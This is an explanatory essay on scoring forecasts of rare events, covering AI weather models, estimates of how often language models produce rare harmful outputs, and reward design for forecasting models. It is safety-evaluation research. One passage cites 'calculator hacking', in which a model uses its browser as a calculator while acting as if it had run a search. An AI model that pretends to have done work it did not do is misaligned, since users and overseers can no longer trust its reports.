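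Part of the remaining disagreement is about what weather actually occurred. Researchers usually check global forecasts against a computer reconstruction of the weather, commonly either ERA5, on which most AI models trained, or the European centre's own operational analysis. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in both. The two AI models clearly beat the European ensemble when checked against the operational analysis, but results against ERA5 were mixed. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 again did better on records, by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. The station data are the most persuasive because neither AI model trained on them directly.

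### Heavy rain in slightly the wrong place

A regional physics-based model can be harder to beat than a global one. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a test on Californian winds in which AI models matched two global physics-based models but clearly did worse than a detailed regional one.

Loveday and Hertneky made a similar comparison for rain, checking 32 months of US forecasts against rain gauges. The AI model was a version of GraphCast with grid cells about 25 km wide, and the physics-based model, HRRR, had 3 km cells. GraphCast scored better than HRRR at every lead time on the threshold-weighted CRPS for roughly the heaviest 1% of six-hour totals when they used only the forecast from the grid cell at each gauge.

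That test puts detailed models at a disadvantage. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 50 mm of rain from a storm but places it over the wrong one of two neighbouring gauges. With a threshold of 30 mm, the model is penalized 20 mm at the gauge that stayed dry and another 20 mm at the one that got the rain. A model that forecasts drizzle everywhere is penalized 20 mm at the second gauge and nothing at the first.

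Loveday and Hertneky therefore treated all the cells around a gauge as equally likely forecasts for it, much as a meteorologist reads a rain map. If half the cells around each gauge show 50 mm and the rest show none, the detailed model's total penalty falls from 40 mm to 10 mm. With neighbourhoods of similar size for both models, HRRR forecast heavy rain better at short lead times, but not at longer ones. On the ordinary CRPS, HRRR scored better at every lead time. A forecaster who reads the map this way has good reason to prefer HRRR for the next few hours, while an app that shows only the nearest cell might do better with GraphCast.

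### A procedure for other fields

The same approach would work for comparing, say, two AI systems that predict machine failures:

1. **Establish what each output means.** One system might give the average expected damage and the other its most likely scenario. Ask both for probabilities if possible.
2. **Fix the events and the answer key in advance.** Define a severe failure from earlier data. If maintenance logs and sensor readings disagree about which failures were severe, run the comparison with both.
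3. **Score every case.** Use an ordinary proper score and one that emphasizes severe failures, and include a baseline that never predicts a severe failure. If the baseline wins, the score may be asking for something the operator doesn't need.
4. **Count misses and false alarms separately.** Then calculate how much worse a miss must be for the ranking to change, and ask the people who bear the costs which side of that figure they are on.
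5. **Recalibrate both systems on one set of cases and score them on another.** If the gap closes, correcting the weaker system may be cheaper than replacing it. Without enough severe failures to fit the correction, this step will mostly measure hindsight.
6. **Decide how close is close enough.** A warning an hour early may be as useful as a punctual one, but a strict comparison would count it as both a false alarm and a miss. Set the tolerance before looking at the scores.

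## Scoring estimates of how often a language model fails

Safety researchers need to estimate how often a language model will produce a particular bad output. Unlike a weather forecast, which covers one day in one place and can soon be checked, this estimate covers all the inputs the model receives. The rate could be once in 100,000 inputs or once in a billion. A model that handles a billion inputs a day would average 10,000 failures a day at the first rate and one a day at the second.

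The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures, but this takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, more than 99% of tests with 65,536 runs would find no failures. Nearly every test of that size would also find none if the rate were 1 in 10 billion. By the 3/n rule, a test of that size with no failures shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 22,000.

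### A benchmark with known rates

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark that uses harmless outputs to test methods that try to improve on counting. They fed three small language models random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction for what comes next.

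They found the true rates by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) strings of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens for each model and kind of string, all with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs, the same 65,536 as in the example above.

Some of the methods use importance sampling, concentrating on inputs that make the chosen token more likely. Others record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it and extrapolate to the rare case.

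### Where the usual scores fall short

A score for estimated failure rates has to work across four orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) want the score to be proper, to stay finite when the estimate is zero, to penalize equal relative errors equally, and to let the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. None of the usual scores meets all four requirements. Below, q is the true rate and p is the estimate.

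Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but the average depends mostly on the least rare outputs. The penalty for a tenfold overestimate is 100 million times as large when the true rate is 1 in 100,000 as when it is 1 in a billion. Squared error also makes zero a safe estimate, because zero always gets a smaller penalty than any estimate more than twice the true rate.

Squaring the difference between the logarithms of p and q solves the scale problem, since a tenfold error then gets the same penalty at any rate. But the logarithm of zero is infinite, and the score isn't proper. Suppose a method can't tell whether an output's rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion, and considers them equally likely. The chance that the next input produces the output is the average of the two, about 1 in 200,000. But the method gets its best expected score by reporting the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1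 in 10 million. Someone using that estimate to plan for 10 million inputs would expect one failure instead of 50.

Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss, which comes from speech processing:

$$\frac{q}{p}-\ln\frac{q}{p}-1$$

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and it is proper, so the undecided method does best by reporting 1 in 200,000. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, but the evaluator can't adjust how much more. It is also infinite when the estimate p is zero, as it often is with importance sampling, because the method finds no input that produces the token.

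To handle estimates of zero, Wu and Hilton transformed every estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on tokens with known rates, then tested the formula on a token they had left out. Parulekar and Liu object that an auditor of a real system has no known rates to fit the formula to. An auditor could fit it on more common outputs, but this works only if a method's bias stays the same as outputs get rarer.

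### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu's alternative is the excess expected score from the burst-pipe example, with weights that grow as the threshold t approaches zero. An evaluator who knows the true rate can compute it directly, without the luck of individual outcomes:

$$B(q,p)=\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}\frac{|t-q|}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

Set ε to zero for the moment, write r for the ratio p/q, and substitute t = qu:

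$$B(q,p)=q^{\,2-\alpha}\int_{\min(r,1)}^{\max(r,1)}|u-1|\,u^{-\alpha}\,du$$

The integral depends only on the relative error. The factor in front depends only on the true rate, so multiplying by q^(α−2) cancels it. The full loss averages over n outputs and allows one more adjustment, γ:

$$\text{SPB}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\,\alpha-2-\gamma}\,B(q_i,p_i)$$

The first parameter, α, sets the relative cost of underestimates. Take an output with a true rate of 1 in 10 million. One method estimates 1 in 100 million and another 1 in a million, so both are wrong by a factor of ten. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the loss works out as

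$$2\sqrt r+\frac{2}{\sqrt r}-4$$

For the underestimate, r is 0.1 and the loss is 0.63 + 6.32 − 4, or 2.96. For the overestimate, r is 10, the first two terms swap places, and the loss is again 2.96. Other values of α favour one side:

| α | Equivalent score for small rates | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score | 1.40 | 6.70 |
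| 1.5 | None | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | None | 40.5 | 0.405 |

(The equivalences ignore constant factors and the weighting by q.) The log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, despite its reputation for harshness towards small probabilities. An evaluator who considers the underestimate about 22 times worse than the overestimate can set α to 2.5.

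The second parameter, γ, adds weight to the rarest outputs. With γ = 1, an output that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much for the same relative error.

The third, ε, keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting it by dividing the lowest true rate by the largest error factor that matters, then dividing by 100. An ε this small hardly affects the loss for ordinary errors, but it determines the loss for an estimate of zero. With α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which they used in their main comparison, that loss is about 30 if the true rate is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000. A ranking that includes methods with many estimates of zero therefore needs to be checked at several values of ε. When Parulekar and Liu did this, their main results held, but the losses of the importance sampling methods fell steeply as ε rose.

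### Weighting by the true rate

Unlike weighting by outcome, weighting by the true rate does not reward exaggeration. An outcome weight changes with what happens after the estimate, but the true rate of a given output is a single number, so it multiplies the penalty for every possible estimate of that output by the same amount. The loss is still zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the weight creates no incentive to misestimate. That is right for a method that can find q exactly, but a method uncertain about q is also uncertain about its weight, like the triage model that couldn't see the specialist's grade. Writing w for the weight and E for the average over the rates that the method considers possible, the best report is

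$$p^*=\frac{E[w\,q]}{E[w]}$$

The method that gives equal odds to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion should report 1 in 200,000. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the best-scoring report is instead 1 in 10 million, the same report that the improper log-space score rewards. With α = 2 and γ = 1, one of the settings that Parulekar and Liu suggest for stress tests of very rare events, the best-scoring report is 1 in 500 million. This setting, meant to emphasize the rarest failures, therefore rewards understating the risk by a factor of 2,500.

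The problem disappears when γ equals α − 2, because every weight is then 1. The Itakura-Saito setting, α = 2 and γ = 0, meets this condition. So does α = 4 with γ = 2, though it penalizes a tenfold underestimate 1,750 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. An evaluator who wants other settings can base the weights on a rough estimate that every method receives in advance.

### The best method depends on the penalty

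Parulekar and Liu scored methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark with different values of α. The two main contenders both work with the model's internal activity. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), from Wu and Hilton, splits each recorded state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. These are the average losses with γ = 0:

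| | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD, α = 1.5 | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| QLD, α = 2 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS, α = 2 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS does better when the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although the gap for the 2-layer model is small enough to count as a tie. QLD does better on all three models when the score penalizes underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu attribute the reversal to QLD's tendency to overestimate, which helps it avoid the larger penalty.

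A few very inaccurate estimates strongly affect the α = 2 averages. If an output has a probability of 1 in 100,000, an estimate that is a million times too low would add about 470 to an average over all 2,048 outputs. For the 4-layer model, one of the eight kinds of string accounts for nearly all of QLD's loss.

Noise in the measured rates used as the true rates matters much less. An output with a rate of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of 48%. That would add only about 0.1 to the loss of a perfect estimate. However, leaving out the outputs that appeared least often weakens GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5, because QLD is more competitive on less rare outputs.

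Neither method beats a fixed guess on these averages. Every true rate in the benchmark lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so a constant answer of 1 in 10 million is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, the penalty for an error of that size is 16.2, less than the lowest average in the table. At α = 2, the penalty for a constant answer of 1 in a million is never more than 6.7. An auditor wouldn't know the range in advance, so a fixed guess isn't a practical alternative, but the comparison shows that the raw estimates are often wrong by more than the true rates vary.

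The estimates still contain useful information. After fitting the correction formula, Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and QLD beat the best constant answer, and that importance sampling did best. Parulekar and Liu, who also fixed a bug that had worsened QLD's results, scored the raw estimates and found importance sampling far behind both QLD and GA-AMLS. As with the weather models, correcting the estimates before scoring them changes which method does best.

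### Should an audit prefer the method that overestimates?

Raising every estimate can make the estimated risk from a group of outputs more accurate, even if it makes most of the individual estimates worse. Suppose a method estimates a rate of 1 in a billion for each of 100 dangerous outputs. It is right about 99 of them, but the last has a true rate of 1 in 100,000, so the average true rate is about 101 in a billion. Multiplying every estimate by 100 makes the 99 correct estimates 100 times too high, but it gets the risk from the whole group almost exactly right. The average Itakura-Saito loss falls from about 100 to 4.5.

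So if an auditor must decide whether a model's total risk is acceptable, and can't tell which estimates are badly wrong, QLD may well be the better choice because it overestimates. Its errors also vary less from one output to the next. On the 2-layer model, it takes just over a second per output, compared with nearly seven minutes for GA-AMLS, so an auditor could check 300 times as many outputs in the same computing time.

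The bias matters more when the auditor wants to know which failure to fix first or whether a fix worked. QLD overestimates the probability of the rarest outputs the most, so its estimates for rare and very rare failures are closer together than the true rates. If developers cut a failure's rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, the estimate might fall much less than the true rate.

Stating a safety margin openly is safer than hiding it in the estimate. An auditor can take the less biased method, multiply its estimates by a factor that reflects how far and how often they have been too low, and publish both the original and adjusted figures. A fair comparison would then fit the best margin for each method on one set of outputs and score the methods on another. GA-AMLS might still do worse, since its errors vary more and would require a larger margin.

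### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a related question: given a test on a few hundred queries, how bad will the worst query be in a much larger deployment? They give each query a risk p, the chance that a reply to it contains the unwanted output. This is informative even if no bad output appears in the test, because some queries come closer than others. They convert the risks into scores,

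$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed.

Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead. The table gives the average error of each method on forecasts of dangerous information, in orders of magnitude:

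| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecast of the worst query's risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the risks were tiny, so the average absolute error was always below 0.02. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

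An average of absolute errors counts underestimates and overestimates equally, so Jones and colleagues also measured how often each method's forecasts were too low. The straight line's were too low 34% of the time, and the baseline's 72%. A forecast of the median would be too low half the time, so the straight line tended to overestimate, which is the more cautious error.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one fixed reply, because measuring the chance of every harmful reply takes a lot of computation. Their forecasts were also accurate in a smaller check with sampled replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) set out to address the limitation of measuring only one reply.

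#### A test on real prompts

The forecasts were no longer cautious when *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that a public dataset marks as toxic. The method forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

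They trace the errors to three causes:

- The usual way of fitting the line to ten scores tends to make it too steep, which pushes the forecast up.
- The true relationship may be curved. The forecast is too high if risks level off among rarer queries and too low if they climb faster than the line.
- The test may lack a rare kind of query altogether, which makes the forecast too low. A kind that makes up 1 in 100 million queries will probably be absent from a test of a million but appear about 100 times in a deployment of 10 billion.

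Jones and colleagues had a language model write their queries from a common set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real prompts. That would make the last cause matter less in their tests. We can't tell from scores on the test queries what is missing from them.

#### Forecasts checked after release

Tests built from real conversations are somewhat less likely to miss kinds of query. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

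They described the results by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller, which is easy to understand but is not a proper scoring rule. They used the log score for the formal comparison. To avoid a prediction of zero, they added half a failure to each count, so a million conversations without a failure gave an estimate of 1 in 2 million.

The log score is proper, but it gives common failures more weight because its penalty for a given relative error grows with the true rate. The simulation predicted 36.5 cases of harassment and 1.3 of extremism per 100,000 replies, and the real figures were 63.4 and 4.6. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 1.7 for harassment and 3.5 for extremism, yet the log score penalized the harassment error more than three times as much.

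In the main result, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. This was due to one error, in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With a perfect forecast for this behaviour alone, the simulation would have scored slightly better than the assumption of unchanged rates.

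Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Methods for estimating rarer failures now work on leading models, but under artificial conditions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce far too much text. Their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that selects tokens from another model's vocabulary. Changing that other model changed the estimated rates, so the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

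Such an estimate is hard to check against real use before release. Detecting a tenfold understatement with the log score requires 21 failures, and if the true rate is 1 in 10 million, it would take about 210 million conversations to see that many. A popular chatbot might reach that number quickly, but its users would already have experienced the failures.

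## Training a model with a reward that emphasizes rare cases

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for forecasts that score well. Under a proper score, forecasting the true probability still earns the highest expected reward, but training rarely produces a model that does this perfectly. The choice between proper scores therefore affects what the model learns. With some common training techniques, forecasting the true probability no longer earns the highest expected reward.

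### Why proper scores train different models

A model with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to represent the true probabilities would learn the same forecasts from every strictly proper score. Wessel and colleagues explain that real models usually have neither the data nor the flexibility, so the choice of score determines which errors remain after training.

Suppose 99% of a factory's machines have a 0.1% risk of failing this month, and the other 1% are worn and have a 10% risk. A crude model always puts the risk for worn machines at exactly ten times the risk for the rest. These are the forecasts that give it the best average score:

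| | Ordinary machines | Worn machines |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.1% | 10% |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| Trained with the log score | 0.18% | 1.8% |

The model can't get both groups right. The Brier-trained version is better for someone who inspects machines with a risk above 5%, because it flags the worn machines. If the threshold is 0.3%, the log-trained version is better, because the Brier-trained one flags every machine in the factory.

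The score also affects how strongly a model learns from each case. Developers often train language models to forecast by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each ending in a probability, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. A larger gap in score produces a larger change. If the event doesn't happen, the gaps between two answers are:

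| Answers | Gap in Brier score | Gap in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1% and 3% | 0.0008 | 0.020 |

When an event doesn't happen, the difference in score between forecasts of 1% and 3% is 250 times smaller than the difference between forecasts of 40% and 60% under the Brier score, but only 20 times smaller under the log score. A model trained with the Brier score on a mix of rare-event and uncertain questions will therefore learn mostly from the uncertain ones.

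### Five rewards for one language model

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper rewards: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, with an average threshold of 20%, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes probabilities near 50%. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and higher scores are better.

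The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and the model read summaries of articles published before each forecast date. It trained on 7,076 questions. Each version then answered 965 new questions five times. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and lower is better in every column:

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
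|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

All five rewards improved the model. Always forecasting the base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The model trained on Beta(2,8) didn't perform best overall, and the log-trained model slightly beat it even on the Beta(2,8) score. But when the researchers counted only one answer per question, the Beta(2,8) model narrowly led on all three measures in the table, so its exact rank means little.

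The five-way comparison used one training run per reward. When the researchers trained models with the log and Brier rewards three times each, the Brier-trained model's Brier score ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. That range is wider than the gap between the scores of the top four rewards in the table.

The models differed more robustly in the kind of error they made. In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models made better use of relevant information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation. Taking the median of five answers helped the Brier-trained model more, possibly because averaging can remove some random variation. Its Brier score fell to 0.1610, compared with 0.1627 for the log-trained model.

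This experiment provides little evidence about rare events. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions, and the researchers didn't report results for low-risk questions separately. They also clipped every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even if all 965 questions had concerned 1% risks, only about ten events would have happened, and detecting a tenfold understatement with the log score requires 21.

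Beta(2,8) isn't a good reward for remote risks. It puts only 0.3% of its weight on thresholds below 1%, compared with 1% for the Brier score. Training a model to forecast one-in-a-thousand disasters would require a reward with far more weight near zero, such as the log score or the setting used for the burst pipe.

### Losses that distort probabilities

Many developers handle rare events with a *class-weighted* loss, which multiplies the penalty by a fixed number whenever the event happens. This number is the outcome weight, and setting it to 99 trains a model to report 50% for an event whose true probability is 1%. Including 99 copies of each rare case in the training data has the same effect.

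If a developer knows the weight w, they can recover the probability p from the model's report r:

$$p=\frac{r}{r+w(1-r)}$$

For a report of 50% and a weight of 99, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 49.5), or 1%. The correction divides the odds by 99, so reports at the top of the scale must be very precise. A report of 99% becomes 50%, and one of 99.9% becomes 91%. If a model can't report more than 99%, its corrected forecast can't exceed 50%. Developers should also check the corrected forecasts on new cases at their natural frequency, since the formula assumes that the model learned the best report exactly.

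Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, trained a model of British winds on the CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed, without a correction. On the windiest tenth of cases, its CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether the wind would be that strong was 18% worse over all cases.

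*Focal loss*, a popular choice in image recognition, reduces the penalty on cases that a model already gets right. If the model gave probability u to what happened, the loss is

$$-(1-u)^{\gamma}\log u$$

The weight in front of the logarithm depends on the probability the model reports, so reporting the true probability no longer gives the best expected score. With γ = 2, a common setting, the best report is about 15% for a 1% risk and about 7% for a 0.1% risk, so a tenfold difference in risk becomes only about a twofold difference in the forecasts.

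This too has a correction. Define

$$g(u)=\frac{(1-u)^{\gamma}}{u}-\gamma(1-u)^{\gamma-1}\log u$$

and the probability behind a report r is

$$p=\frac{g(1-r)}{g(r)+g(1-r)}$$

Unless there is some other reason to use these losses, training with a proper score is simpler.

### Clipping

Clipping probabilities keeps the log score finite, but with the 0.1% limit that Turtel and colleagues used, answers of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 receive the same reward for any given outcome. The reward therefore doesn't train the model to distinguish between them.

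Another version of the limit rewards understating risk. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent that searches old news articles and then forecasts. Some of their tests used a log score that treats the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.1% but doesn't change the forecast. They point out that if the true risk is below 0.1%, forecasting zero gets a better expected score than forecasting the true risk. The same calculation shows that this holds for any risk below about 0.27%. Their main model avoided the problem because they trained it with the Brier score.

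It is safer to clip the forecast itself at both ends, with a limit well below the smallest risk that matters. A limit of 1 in 10 million raises the largest possible penalty from 6.9 to only 16.1. The answer format matters too. If the instructions ask for a percentage between 1 and 99, as in one of the experiments described below, the model can't give a risk of 1 in 1,000. Allowing answers in the form "1 in 20,000" may help.

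### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares a model's answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division, unlike the subtraction, changes which forecast is best.

Suppose an event has a 10% risk and the model's answers cluster closely around 10%. The rewards vary nine times as much between answers if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. For any smooth proper score, this ratio is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the answers cluster around. Dividing the rewards by their spread therefore shrinks the update from an event nine times as much as the update from a non-event. This is equivalent to giving events a weight of 1/9, which lowers the odds that training aims for from 1:9 to 1:81,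 a forecast of about 1.2%. As the answers fall, the imbalance grows and the target falls further.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this collapse in a simulation with 20 kinds of event. Under standard GRPO, forecasts for every kind with a probability below 50% fell to the lowest value allowed, and the rest rose to the highest. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They got a similar result when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the outcomes of gene experiments. The error there was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

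Accuracy barely changed in either test, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The collapse would be especially harmful for rare events, because nearly all of them have a probability below 50% and would get the same forecast.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and measured the results with a Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all possible answers. Training with the log score as the reward gave a Brier score of 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Training with the Brier score as the reward gave 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, though invalid answers caused some of that gap. They also showed that the division can flatten a forecast as well as sharpen it when a question has more than two possible answers.

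Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any weights a developer sets in advance. If every reward for a high-stakes question is 20 times larger, the standard deviation is too, so the update barely changes. Turtel and colleagues left out the division. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it lowers forecast quality by keeping the model's answers close to its old ones.

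### Too few events to learn from

A model can't learn much, even from a perfect reward, if the event almost never happens. A training set of 7,076 questions about one-in-a-thousand risks would contain about seven events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on estimating how often a language model produces a rare output, notes that data on rare events give a model little direct guidance.

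*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) tested how much the randomness of single outcomes slows learning. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One copy of a small model was rewarded based on the true percentage, and another based on a yes or no drawn at random with that probability. In one run, the second copy learned nearly as well as the first. In another, it did little better than a copy rewarded only for the format of its answers. The randomness would matter much more with probabilities near zero, where most samples contain no events.

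Levy instead rewarded a model for matching prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up closer to the market's prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model of the time. A price gives the model something to learn from on every question, including those where the event doesn't happen. But the model also learns the market's mistakes, and matching prices doesn't show that it can forecast outcomes. Many of the disasters that matter most also have no active market to supply prices.

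Ye and colleagues got more training out of each event by asking for forecasts on several dates before the outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks and improved the Brier score on new events from 0.668 to 0.626. The untrained model scored 0.731. For rare events, this method can teach a model how risk changes as a crisis approaches, but four forecasts before a bank failure still give the model only one failure to learn from.

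### Training wind forecasts for the tail

Weather researchers have tested rare-event training more directly. The models are much simpler than language models, but the data contain many more extremes.

After their experiment with outcome weights, Wessel and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a threshold-weighted CRPS, which is proper. The model corrects the Met Office's wind forecasts for 124 British stations two days ahead, and describes the uncertainty with a bell-shaped curve cut off at zero. They counted only thresholds above the level that winds exceeded a tenth of the time at each station. On new data, the threshold-weighted score improved by about 1.3% on average, while the ordinary CRPS got 3.6% worse. (A second type of curve lost 2.9%.)

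A curve with only two adjustable settings, its position and width, can't fit both ordinary and extreme winds perfectly, just as the crude factory model couldn't fit both groups of machines. Adding the ordinary CRPS to the training objective reduced the loss of overall accuracy. When thresholds in the tail counted 21 times as much as the rest, the model kept nearly all of its gain on extreme winds, and its ordinary CRPS worsened by only 1.6%.

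Weighted training also needed a lot of data. It reliably improved the weighted score only when the researchers pooled many stations, and higher thresholds required more stations. With few or no observations above the threshold, the model could be badly wrong, though training on a mix of the weighted and ordinary scores helped.

More flexible models may lose less performance on ordinary cases when training emphasizes rare ones. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, trained models for Dutch weather stations with a weight that rose smoothly with wind speed and never reached zero. Simple linear models got better at predicting extreme winds but worse at predicting ordinary ones. The best neural networks improved on extremes without a significant loss elsewhere, after the researchers tuned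 the weights separately for each model.

#### Rewarding tail calibration

In a follow-up study on the British stations, Wessel and colleagues compared two additions to the ordinary CRPS. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS for winds above 12.5 metres per second. The other was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, based on the distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. They tried both on a linear model, a neural network that outputs a bell-shaped curve and a generative network that outputs samples. The table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, so a negative number is a loss:

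| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Threshold-weighted CRPS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted score | 45 | −14 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65 | −187 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 49 | 10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2 | −16 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Generative network | Weighted score | 49 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
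| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57 | −42 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Adding the weighted score nearly halved tail miscalibration in all three models and hardly affected the ordinary CRPS. The direct penalty was less reliable and worsened the threshold-weighted CRPS every time. The linear model's overall calibration error was small to begin with, so the 187% loss was less serious than it looks. Even so, the weighted score seems the better first choice.

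The direct penalty covered both occurrence and severity. When the researchers penalized errors in severity alone, every other measure got much worse.

They also trained each of the two networks 100 times from different random starting points. The ordinary CRPS was almost the same every time, but tail calibration varied widely. Some versions of the first network were fairly well calibrated for strong winds, and others were very poorly calibrated. A developer who trained one model and checked only its ordinary CRPS could not have told which kind it was. Adding either term made tail calibration vary less between versions.

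### A procedure for training

These experiments don't establish the best reward for a language model that forecasts rare disasters, but they do suggest a sensible way to look for one:

1. Work out which probabilities or sizes of loss would change a decision, and choose a proper score with substantial weight there. If a precaution is worth taking at a risk of 0.1%, the reward, the clipping limit and the answer format all have to distinguish risks well below that level.
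2. Add an unweighted proper score so that the model keeps learning about ordinary cases. Try several mixtures on cases kept out of training, because the two scores usually have different scales and an equal mixture has no special meaning.
3. Before using real data, run the full training code on invented events with known probabilities, such as 0.1%, 1% and 20%. If the forecasts settle somewhere else despite plenty of data, look for an outcome weight, a clipping limit or a division by the spread of rewards.
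4. Count the independent rare events in the training data. If there are only a handful, pool similar places or cases, or lower the threshold, before making the weights any larger.
5. Train several versions from different random starting points and compare how they do on extremes.
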